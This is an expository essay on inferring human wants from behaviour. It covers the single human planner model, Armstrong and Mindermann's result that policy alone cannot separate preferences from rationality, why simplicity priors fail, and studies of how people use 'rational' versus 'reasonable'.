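# Judgements of rationality and the single human planner model

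## What is a model of the human planner?

A model of the human planner describes how people get from what they want to what they do. Economists, cognitive scientists and artificial intelligence researchers rely on one, openly or not, whenever they infer what a person wants from the person's actions. They can't make that inference without some idea of how well the person pursues those wants. The simplest version, the single human planner model, assumes that everyone plans in the same way and that people differ only in what they want.

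### The gym member

Some people pay for a gym every month and seldom go. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the contracts and daily attendance records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, the average member of this group paid the club about $1,400, roughly $600 more than they would have paid using ten-visit passes.

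A gym member who rarely goes may want exercise but plan badly, so she signs up expecting to go often and then stays home most evenings. Or she may want leisure, and her only mistake was letting a salesman talk her into joining in January. A friend who wants to help has to know which is true, because the friend should offer to train with her if she wants exercise but help her cancel if she wants leisure.

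Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, supply terms in which to put this exactly. Her *policy*, π, is a complete description of what she does in every situation, including situations that never come up (a month of free entry, say). Her *reward function*, R, is a numerical description of what she wants: it gives each situation and action a value, in their version a number between −1 and 1. Her *planner*, p, is the mapping from her reward function to her policy, and it contains all her skill, errors and biases. When a planner and a reward function together reproduce the policy, so that

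p(R) = π,

the pair is a *decomposition* of that policy.

The gym member's policy has at least two decompositions. In one, R assigns a high value to exercise, and p makes her overestimate her future willpower. In the other, R assigns a high value to evenings at home, and p is rational except for a small mistake at the front desk. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider others, including a member who makes no mistake because she dislikes paying at every visit or likes the benefits of membership. All of these pairs fit the same turnstile records.

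A survey helps somewhat. Members predicted 9.50 visits a month, but the actual figure was 4.17. This is hard to reconcile with the member who makes no mistake, and DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, though they grant that persuasion by the clubs' employees could account for most of their findings. But answering a survey is behaviour too, and the forecast is evidence of what members believed only if they answered sincerely and not, for instance, to sound sporty. Taking the answers at face value already assumes something about how people's wants affect what they say. The difficulty is general, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour singles out one decomposition. The observer has to add a *normative assumption*, an assumption about rewards or planners that observation of behaviour cannot supply.

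The gym member's inflated forecast is a false belief, but the model treats it as part of her planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) defines the planner as a function of the reward function and a description of how the world works. The gym member's planner therefore receives the true facts about her evenings and returns the policy of someone whose evenings are different. In an interview with Rohin Shah, Filan (2020) objected that the typical human bias does not look like this, since nobody has an exact model of the world in their brain. Shah agreed. The planner is a modelling device that covers everything about a person's conduct except what they want, and it need not correspond to any part of the mind.

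### Running the equation backwards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Cognitive scientists use a closely related approach, *inverse planning*, which applies Bayesian inference to an agent's actions to infer its goals and beliefs. In both cases, the researcher starts from π, or a sample of it, assumes something about p, and searches for an R that fits.

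The crudest assumption is that people plan perfectly. Under this assumption, a woman who pays for a gym membership but rarely goes must enjoy owning the membership. A weaker and very common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality: people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and the worse an error would be, the less often they make it. This works for a driver who occasionally takes the wrong exit, but not for habits. Suppose the gym member wants to exercise but stays at home on twenty-six evenings out of thirty. Boltzmann rationality treats this as the same random mistake made twenty-six times, so a researcher can fit her record far more easily by supposing that she prefers to stay at home. Shah, speaking to Filan, compared this to a coin that comes up tails every time a person faces a certain choice.

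Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They point out that a model may predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values. This failure is due to *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner the researcher assumed and the one that produced the behaviour, and more data on the person's smoking will not correct it.

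### Why not simply predict people?

A computer needs p to improve on a person's behaviour, though with enough data it can often predict that behaviour without dividing it into wants and planning. Paul Christiano, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer can imitate the person perfectly but can do no more than that. An assistant built on such a table would renew the gym contract every month and stay at home. To do better than the person, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to separate the behaviour worth keeping from the behaviour worth dropping. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

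*Regret*, in the technical sense, is the value lost, as measured by the true reward function, by following a given policy instead of the best one. If the member wants leisure, the best policy was never to join, and her regret is mostly the fees. If she wants exercise, her regret also includes the missed exercise, and an assistant that cancels her membership may well add to the loss.

Economists also need a model of the human planner, even when no assistant is involved. If DellaVigna and Malmendier had seen only the gym contracts, and assumed that buyers forecast their own attendance correctly, they would have concluded that monthly members go at least twice a week. They would then have overstated the health benefits of joining a gym.

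Christiano thinks that simple error models can serve for a task like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person is imperfectly pursuing was never well defined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumptions that behaviour approximately maximises anything and that a reward function can represent human preferences. It argues that some values are incommensurable and that people construct their preferences rather than consult them. The worry is that R might not represent what the person wants, even if the pair (p, R) reproduces their policy. Some such pair always exists, because a planner can be any mapping, so a good fit to behaviour doesn't resolve the worry.

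### One planner, one form, or one each

Let Ruth and Tom be two gym members with reward functions R₁ and R₂ and policies π₁ and π₂. A researcher who wants to infer both reward functions can set up the planner in three ways:

- The *single human planner model* has one fixed planner for both of them: p(R₁) = π₁ and p(R₂) = π₂.
- A *shared-form model* has a planner with the same structure for both, and parameters θ that the researcher fits to each: p(R₁, θ₁) = π₁ and p(R₂, θ₂) = π₂.
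- With *separate planners*, p₁(R₁) = π₁ and p₂(R₂) = π₂, and p₁ and p₂ need have nothing in common.

The single planner model makes the very strong assumption that everyone plans in the same way. If Ruth goes to the gym four times a month and Tom goes nine times, and their circumstances match, then under this model the whole difference must come from what they want. Tom cannot have more willpower, because willpower is part of the planner, which is the same for both. The assumption also makes the model easy to use, because whatever a researcher learns about planning from Ruth applies to Tom.

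Evans and colleagues built a shared-form model that describes each agent by five things: a utility function (their term for R), a set of beliefs, a number for how steeply the agent discounts the future, a number for how noisy its choices are, and a type. The type specifies whether the agent discounts the future inconsistently and, if so, whether it is *sophisticated* and foresees its own later temptations, or *naive* and does not. Everything except the utility function belongs to θ.

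In the gym example, Ruth is naive and takes the flat-rate contract because she expects to go all the time. Tom is sophisticated. He has the same wants and the same tendency to put off exercise, but he takes the contract as a commitment, because a visit with no fee is harder to put off. A researcher who assumes one fixed planner cannot represent this difference. A researcher who lets the planner vary can, but must estimate several more quantities for each person from the same limited behaviour used to infer R.

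Giving each person a separate planner is the least restrictive option, but it is too permissive. Nothing we learn about Ruth helps us understand Tom, and because each planner could be anything, each person's behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

How much the single model differs from the shared-form one depends on what the planner may take as an input. Shah raised this point with Filan about environments. A function that looks up which environment it is in and returns a different policy for each is technically one planner for all of them. Likewise, a planner that first checks whether Ruth or Tom is acting is technically one planner for both. The claim that a single planner fits everyone is therefore meaningful only if the planner is reasonably simple and does not depend on who is acting.

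Shah and colleagues make a much weaker assumption than the single human planner model. They suppose that one demonstrator plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks. They call even this assumption strong, because a person probably has different biases in different kinds of task. The single human planner model also requires different people to plan in the same way.

### Two ways to fail

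Ruth and Tom may plan differently. In the gym records, the members who paid most per visit also tended to wait longest between their last visit and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier suggest that this is because some members are more naive, or more overconfident, than others. They inferred this from the pattern and did not measure naivety, but if they are right, a model with one fixed planner will be wrong about the most and least naive members.

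The model can also fail because the people who assess the behaviour disagree. Behaviour alone does not determine the decomposition, so something else has to. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition reasonable when it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. A *rationality judgement* is a person's verdict on whether an action, their own or another's, was a sensible way to pursue the agent's ends, and the person who gives it is the *judge*. If judges disagree about which actions are errors, they will divide the same policy differently between p and R, and there will be no agreed planner even for Ruth alone.

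In a mild case from the interview, Shah gave eating cake as an example of an act in which a short-term bias might override a person's care for health. Filan replied that a person can care about living long and still eat some cake. Shah agreed, and said he meant only that an observer should not infer too much from it. The two could differ over how much of the act was a mistake without learning anything more about the eater.

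Whether people plan differently and whether judges disagree are separate questions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose everybody preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow, to the same degree. One judge might still call this a planning error and put it into p, while another treated it as a real desire for money sooner and put it into R. They would then attribute different planners to people who all behave the same way.

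In the reverse case, judges agree but people's behaviour differs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Even if every judge calls this an error, people may be prone to it in very different degrees, and a planner with one fixed strength of anchoring would then be wrong about most of them. So a survey in which judges from two countries explain the same act differently does not show that people in those countries act differently. Likewise, an experiment that finds twice as much anchoring in Tom as in Ruth does not show what either of them thinks of anchoring.

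The two problems are connected, though, because findings about how people plan depend on some agreement about what counts as a want. Measuring how far judges agree doesn't depend on such findings, since researchers can just ask them. To show that Ruth and Tom plan differently, a researcher must first hold their wants fixed. Economists have ways of doing this. Filan mentions paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who would like to win. But it is a normative assumption that Ruth and Tom care about the prize and nothing else in the room. A judge who rejects it can attribute the whole difference between them to R₁ and R₂.

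One fixed planner, chosen with the help of people's judgements about which actions are rational, could serve for everyone only if the people it models plan similarly enough that the differences do little harm. The people judging rationality would also have to agree, or disagree only in ways that have little effect on the inferred reward functions.

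## Why can behaviour alone not show how rational someone is?

Nora always picks tea over coffee. She might like tea and know how to get it, which is the obvious explanation, but she might also prefer coffee and choose badly every time, or care about neither drink and take tea by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that watching her for longer would never settle the matter. Even an observer who knew her complete policy and everything about her surroundings, which is all that observation could supply, couldn't work out what she wants or how well she pursues it.

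### Any reward function fits

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose Nora orders tea, but her reward function gives 1 to coffee and −1 to tea. The planner "order tea regardless" maps this reward function to what she does. It would produce the same behaviour if she cared only about snow.

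An observer can start with any guess about what Nora wants and always find a planner that turns those wants into π. The observer can also start with a guess about her planner and nearly always find wants to match. This fails only if no reward function would make that planner produce π.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every value in R leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees a rational agent in enough different environments. If Nora is rational, a café could find out how much she likes tea by raising its price until she switches. But this works only if she responds sensibly to prices. If nobody knows her planner, she might keep buying tea at £6 a cup because she loves it or because she never reads the menu, and observing her in a new environment only adds behaviour that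 fits both explanations.

Probability theory doesn't get round this. To update on Nora's policy, an observer needs the probability of that policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is the probability we give each planner before seeing any evidence. The sum is undefined without it, and we can't learn it by watching Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

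### Half of everything there is to lose

Suppose a waiter has to choose Nora's drink, knowing her policy but not her reward function. Each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her, so she can lose at most 2 on one cup, when he brings a drink worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If he always brings tea and she is a coffee lover who orders badly, she loses 2 every time. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever drink she loves. He can't guarantee a smaller average loss, because favouring either drink increases her loss if she loves the other.

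The general argument is short. Let σ be the waiter's policy and V the total value it earns. Whatever σ earns under R it loses under −R, so σ drops out when we add the two regrets:

Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = max V − min V

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies, valued by R. The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy. At least one of the two regrets on the left must therefore be half of that or more, and the waiter can't rule out either R or −R.

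This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a result showing that no method does well in every case unless it assumes something about which cases will arise. Armstrong and Mindermann took it from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents with faulty reward signals. In one example, a household robot's sensor gives a maximum reward reading in the shower. That reading may come from a short circuit, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the faulty one. Everitt and colleagues pair each true reward function with its mirror image, and each pattern of faults with a mirrored pattern, so that both combinations give the robot the same readings. In Nora's case, the planner takes the place of the fault. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar bound for an agent that might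 have to serve any reward function or its inverse. In a world of two states, the agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half of the attainable value.

A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which published Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem and that extending it to preferences took little work. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their other result, which concerns simplicity. That advice seems right, since it is hardly surprising that an observer who assumes nothing about planners can't infer preferences from behaviour.

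### Five accounts of a tea drinker

A sensible account of Nora that includes a mistake helps show what simplicity can and can't do. Suppose she likes tea but would enjoy an iced coffee more on hot afternoons. She orders tea then too, out of habit. Call this decomposition (ṗ, Ṙ).

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate pairs*, decompositions that fit the policy perfectly without explaining it. The first combines an *indifferent planner*, which returns π for every reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under this account, Nora orders tea even though she wants nothing.

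The second pair uses a *greedy planner*, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Nora then wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never errs. The third pair reverses both parts. An *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is −R_π. Now Nora dislikes tea and reliably picks the drink she likes least.

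The same reversal works on the sensible account. If we define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), then −ṗ(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. In this *negated pair*, Nora prefers coffee except on hot afternoons, and she orders badly except on hot afternoons, when her habitual order happens to be the drink she wants.

| Decomposition | What Nora wants | How she chooses | Best drink to bring her, ordinary day / hot afternoon |
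|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Tea, but iced coffee in the heat | Well, but by habit in the heat | Tea / coffee |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Tea, whatever she wants | Either / either |
| Greedy planner | Whatever she does | Perfectly | Tea / tea |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid whatever she does | As badly as possible | Coffee / coffee |
| Negated sensible | Coffee, but tea in the heat | Badly, except in the heat | Coffee / tea |

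All five predict every cup she will ever order, yet they give the waiter different instructions.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually get around no-free-lunch theorems with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its probability, so a hypothesis twenty bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely.

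Favouring shorter pairs does not eliminate the strange accounts of Nora, because the degenerate pairs are within a few instructions of the shortest pair that fits her behaviour. For any pair that fits, applying p to R gives her policy π, and this takes one brief instruction. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair is that program plus a few instructions, such as "ignore the reward and run π", or "give 1 if the action matches π, and choose the highest number".

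The number of instructions a program needs depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" encodes the sensible account of Nora and every other account takes millions of symbols. Applying Occam's razor in that language would give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it in. Defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem, so Armstrong and Mindermann use a narrower definition. They list the operations needed to turn any fitting pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negation. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c to the length of the program. In an ordinary language, c should be small, since choosing the highest number, for example, takes only a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

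The proofs follow quickly from this definition. In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs lie within c of the shortest fitting pair, and every fitting pair lies within c of its negation. The proofs depend heavily on the definition, so a NeurIPS reviewer pressed for an upper limit on c. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so if c is large, a pair can be "among the simplest" along with a vast number of others.

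The result about negation is harder to dismiss, because it holds however simple the sensible account is. Engineers write some programs to maximise a reward and others to minimise a cost, and changing a sign turns one kind into the other. You can't tell from a program's length whether the number attached to tea measures how strongly Nora seeks it or how strongly she avoids it. One version may be a few bits shorter, but which one could depend only on the choice of programming language.

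The razor also fails under other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones counts against the greedy planner, which has to run π once for every drink on the menu, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs π only once. The greedy planner can also be nearly as fast if it may read the source code of its reward function, detect that the code is a wrapper around π and run π directly. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a patchwork in which Nora is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

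### The argument from contingency

The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but the sensible pair may be no longer than they are. In the toy case it is longer, since "always order tea" takes one line and the sensible account has to mention heat, habit and iced coffee. A real person's policy, though, is enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it might already contain something like wants and planning.

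Armstrong and Mindermann believe, but don't prove, that a decomposition people would endorse is not close to the minimum complexity (their Conjecture 9). A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable decomposition, and anyone who had that would probably have solved the original problem. An earlier draft contained a formal version that assumed a reasonable decomposition carries a lot of information beyond the policy. A reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but then found their explanation of it convincing and raised the paper's score.

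Their main argument for the conjecture concerns the judges and runs as follows:

1. A decomposition is reasonable if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality.
2. Those judgements vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently, people within one culture have disagreed about which gamble is rational, some changed their minds after hearing an argument, and people's answers about their own values have shifted with the order of the questions.
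3. The judges may disagree even when they all know the same policy, so the policy doesn't determine their verdicts.
4. To specify one reasonable decomposition, we therefore need information that is not in π: the judge's culture, personality and history, and how somebody put the question.
5. This extra information makes the program longer, so the reasonable decomposition is more complex than π, and more complex than degenerate pairs that are barely longer than π.

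If this is right, a decomposition of Nora's behaviour partly describes whoever made the decomposition. It also means that we can't simply ask Nora which of her choices were mistakes, because her answer would depend on her history and on how we asked.

The last step of the argument is weak. Picking one option out of n takes about log₂ n bits. If judges disagree only about whether Nora's tea on hot afternoons is a mistake, specifying a judge's view adds one bit to the program. Picking one of a thousand possible verdicts would add about ten bits, and a c-reasonable language may already allow more slack than that. The argument therefore works only if judges disagree about a great many separate things. The studies cited for premise 2 show that judges disagree, but not how much.

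Armstrong and Mindermann give two supporting arguments. First, human biases are intricate, and a full account would have to explain details such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much such arguments show. One praised the paper as a theoretical case for studying human irrationality, while another complained that it made strong claims without any human data.

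### Does the razor fail everywhere?

A deeper objection to the conjecture is that something can contain more information than the policy without being more complex than it. For example, the shortest program that prints the first million digits of the square root of 2 is a method for calculating square roots. You can't tell from the digits which method produced them, so the program contains information that the digits lack. Yet it is the shortest description of the digits, and in that sense no more complex than they are. Similarly, the shortest program for Nora's policy might be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, which would make them slightly longer.

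The sensible pair determines both the policy and how much Nora loses through error in each situation. The indifferent and greedy pairs give a loss of zero everywhere, and the anti-greedy pair gives a loss of one for every cup. A program for the sensible pair must produce both the policy and Nora's varying losses. If those losses can't be calculated from the policy in some simple way, the sensible pair needs a longer program than the others.

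The two sides dispute whether it can be calculated that way, so neither argument is decisive. The answer depends on how people work. If Nora's brain stores wants in one part and plans with another, a short description of her brain will probably have a similar division. If her brain isn't divided that way, someone has to draw the line between wants and planning, which takes extra code.

Physicists explain a sequence of events by laws acting on starting conditions, and degenerate pairs exist in physics too. One combines an empty starting state with the law "these events happen". Another combines a starting state that already contains every event with a law that does nothing. If short degenerate pairs stop Occam's razor from working for Nora, they should also stop it from working in physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

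One answer is that prediction doesn't need the division, so the razor can be used to identify Nora's policy just as it can be used to identify the course of events. But physicists also ask what would have happened if things had started differently, which requires separating laws from starting conditions. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between treating people as having preferences in order to predict them and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences.

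Physicists see the same laws act on many different starting conditions, but Nora has only one reward function and one policy. Nobody can give her different wants and watch what the same planner does with them.

The single human planner model, which treats other people as the same planner with different wants, only partly fills this gap. Suppose Omar always picks coffee. An indifferent planner returns the same policy for everyone, so it can't account for both him and Nora, but the greedy and anti-greedy planners each can. If a sensible shared planner fits them both, its negation does too, with both reward functions reversed. The model therefore rules out one of the three degenerate pairs, but the observer still can't tell whether Nora likes tea.

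Philosophers also disagree about whether the razor is justified in general. Daniel Herrmann claims that learning theory gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses, because equally efficient algorithms could prefer the most complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that the full theory rules out such algorithms. Their defence would not help the waiter, though, because the negated pair is about as simple as the original.

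### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Later work examines how much ambiguity remains when the planner is given. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the planner a behavioural model and work out which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each standard model.

Suppose the café also serves water and never runs out of tea. If we know that Nora chooses perfectly and she always orders tea, we can't tell whether she would rather have coffee or water. If she were Boltzmann-rational, she would occasionally order each of them by mistake, and we could tell which she liked better because she would order it more often. By Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between reward functions, the ambiguity is large for perfectly rational agents and zero for Boltzmann-rational ones. Knowing the planner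 can therefore settle almost everything that matters in a given environment, but not what happens elsewhere. For a wide range of planners, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour now but differs substantially once the environment or the agent's discounting of the future changes.

Skalse and Abate also prove that making a learner favour some reward functions, such as simpler ones, can't remove this kind of ambiguity. If two reward functions produce the same policy, the learner receives the same data and gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them unless the difference doesn't matter for the task. Picking an answer from the middle of the possible range can at best halve the learner's worst error. These results describe the worst case across all possible reward functions, so a learner with accurate assumptions about what people commonly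 want could still be right most of the time. Ruling out some reward functions in advance can also reduce the ambiguity, but deciding which ones requires a normative assumption.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same approach to agents who, like the naive gym member, may discount the future inconsistently. A learner there, too, can only be expected to find some reward function that produces the observed policy.

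Some researchers respond by collecting other kinds of evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to have people give feedback on a system's behaviour instead. But feedback, like the gym members' survey answers, is also behaviour. Armstrong (2020) makes the same point in *Learning human preferences* about books, psychology papers and the combined behaviour of every human being. An algorithm could treat all of it as more behaviour to predict, as a sensible listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. He adds that this does not justify general scepticism. A few labelled examples of biases and preferences might or might not be enough to make the rest of the evidence usable.

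### Why people agree anyway

People routinely judge what others want, and how rational they are, from their behaviour. Anyone who watches Nora order tea will conclude that she likes it, not that she hates it and has terrible judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree in such judgements, although they give no figure for how often. Because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation.

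The negated pair is the clearest support for this. The sensible account of Nora and its negation are about equally simple and fit her behaviour equally well, however much of it we observe. Yet everyone chooses the sensible one, so something else must be making them agree. Armstrong suggests that people have a built-in way of interpreting one another, largely by projecting their own preferences and beliefs. Upbringing could also explain part of the agreement, but a child who learns from her parents' behaviour must already have some way of interpreting it.

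Judges can share many assumptions and still disagree, as the argument from contingency requires, because there are so many possible decompositions. Suppose Nora's life contains a hundred kinds of situation, and in each one a judge has to decide whether she did what she wanted or made a mistake. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of verdicts. If all judges agree about ninety-five of the situations and split over the other five, they have ruled out all but 32 sets, but a judge's background still affects which of the 32 she picks.

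How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on what is at stake in those five situations. If they are all about iced coffee, a waiter can pick any of the 32 without doing Nora much harm. If one of them is about whether she really wants to leave her job, judges who agree on everything else could still give her opposite advice.

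## What do people mean when they call an action rational?

Suppose an experimenter gives Leila $10 and lets her share it with a stranger she will never meet. She gives away $5. One judge calls this irrational because she could have kept all the money, and another calls it sensible because an even split is fair. They may not disagree about Leila if the first is judging whether she did well for herself and the second whether she acted decently. Until we know which standard a judge is using, we can't use the verdict to decide whether to attribute Leila's gift to her planner or to her reward function.

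*Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) lists several standards that researchers use for rationality: logic, probability theory, decision theory, game theory and a looser idea of behaviour that suits an agent's surroundings and limited resources. The first four are fairly consistent with each other. For example, a logical error also violates probability theory. The last can conflict with them, because a rule of thumb that violates the laws of probability may still work well in the situations where someone uses it.

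Academic writers often treat "rational" and "reasonable" as near synonyms. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines rationality as being guided by reasons "or being reasonable". Most other people seem to use the two words differently. *The varying rationality of weakness of the will* argues that lay people are competent users of the word "rational", which appears slightly more often than "delicious" in a large corpus of American English. Everyday usage matters for a planner model if, as Armstrong and Mindermann propose, the test of a decomposition is whether it fits people's judgements about rationality.

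### How people use the two words

Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked 239 online workers for the first three characteristics that came to mind when they thought of people who behave rationally, and of people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped a good deal. Participants described both as calm, thoughtful and intelligent, and "rational" was among the most common descriptions of a reasonable person, as "reasonable" was of a rational person. But they more often called rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair. In a second study, participants expected a rational person to search all the alternatives for the best one, and a reasonable person to accept an option that was good enough.

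The researchers then collected the nouns that most often accompany each word in published texts. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis marked which nouns concerned an individual's attributes or benefits ("self") and which concerned other people or changing circumstances ("precaution"). For Russian, the coders worked from 100 randomly chosen sentences instead.

| Texts | About the individual: "rational" / "reasonable" | About context: "rational" / "reasonable" |
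|---|---|---|
| English-language web news | 33% / 6% | 4% / 40% |
| American soap operas | 36% / 23% | 10% / 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% / 38% | 43% / 72% |
| Spanish and Portuguese books, Russian texts | 45–70% / 15–18% | 5–14% / 43–56% |

The pattern is the same everywhere, though chance could explain the first soap opera comparison. The coders agreed only moderately about context in the court opinions and in the Spanish and Portuguese books. Counts like these include stock phrases such as "reasonable doubt", which may reveal little about what a speaker is thinking when judging someone's behaviour.

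A smaller finding is more relevant to planners. In phrases such as "rational thing to do", news writers were 1.4 times as likely to use "the" with "rational" as with "reasonable", and 3.8 times as likely to use "a" with "reasonable" as with "rational". This suggests that people think a situation has one rational action but may have several reasonable ones.

### Three economic games

Grossmann and colleagues used three standard games to test whether the distinction affects judgements of particular actions. Leila was playing the *Dictator Game*, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. In three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to give on average 7 to 20 per cent more than a rational one. The amounts participants said they would give fell in between.

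In a *Commons Dilemma*, several players draw from a shared pool. Each gains by taking more, but they all suffer if everybody does. Participants expected rational people to take 12 per cent more than reasonable people.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate. They split almost evenly on what a rational person would do, with 197 expecting defection and 190 expecting cooperation.

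Grossmann and colleagues conclude that the everyday idea of rationality resembles the one in game theory. The even split fits poorly with that conclusion, because in game theory a selfish player should defect in a single round. Nearly half the participants either misread the game or thought that a rational person would care about something besides her own winnings.

Participants also distinguished reasonableness from kindness. In a two-round version of the game, they rated player A after seeing both players' first moves. If A had cooperated and B had defected, they thought it more rational and more reasonable for A to defect in the second round than to cooperate again. If A had defected and B had cooperated, they thought defecting and cooperating were equally rational for A, but only cooperating was reasonable. They considered it reasonable, but not kind, to punish a player who had failed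 to return a favour.

Thinking of one of the standards also slightly changed what people said they would do. The researchers asked 1,116 people to recall a time when somebody had acted either reasonably or rationally, and then to play the Dictator Game with $10. Those who recalled a reasonable act offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational one offered $3.96. The money was hypothetical, which may have affected the offers. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) found that hypothetical offers cluster around the even split more than paid ones do. This matters less for the predictions about rational and reasonable people, because those were judgements about somebody else.

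Which standard people prefer also depends on whose interests the agent serves. In the three games and in scenarios about negotiations, lawsuits and management, participants tended to want a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side. So someone may well praise her own lawyer for a tactic she would condemn if her opponent's lawyer used it.

### Bankers, merchants and barterers

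Nearly all the participants so far lived in North America. Grossmann and colleagues therefore repeated the Dictator Game and the word task with about 600 people in Pakistan. Roughly half were well-educated bank employees in Islamabad. The rest were street merchants with less schooling and rural people who lived mostly by barter. Participants said what a rational person and a reasonable person would each give out of 1,000 rupees.

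The researchers had thought the distinction might be weaker among less educated people outside the West, but it was stronger. Merchants and barterers clearly expected reasonable people to give more than rational people. The bankers' answers leaned the same way, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, participants with more education expected less extra generosity from a reasonable person. People evidently don't need Western schooling to tell the two standards apart.

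It is hard to know whether education itself made the difference. The bankers filled in a questionnaire, while interviewers read the questions aloud to the merchants and barterers. People may describe reasonable people more generously when talking to a visitor than when writing alone. The groups also differed in occupation and in where they lived. The translation may also have made the distinction sharper than it is in everyday Urdu, because the researchers chose the Urdu words with help from experts in law and economics, the two disciplines from which they had taken the distinction.

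### Which standard for which task?

*The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) tested in a further set of studies whether "rational" means using your head and "reasonable" means using your heart. It reports 2,130 participants from English-speaking Western countries (although the samples it lists add up to 2,114) and 697 from China. The Western participants regarded both as ways of thinking carefully. When they described a person of sound judgement, they associated both words with "thoughtful" more than with "intuitive".

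Participants chose between a rational and a reasonable person for eleven roles. They preferred a rational chief executive, investment banker, army captain, maths teacher and family doctor. They preferred a reasonable school principal, English teacher, mother, father, romantic partner and colleague. The researchers had predicted that participants would prefer a reasonable family doctor, which shows that even people who study the distinction can't always tell which standard others will apply. Participants also rated both qualities at least moderately necessary in every role.

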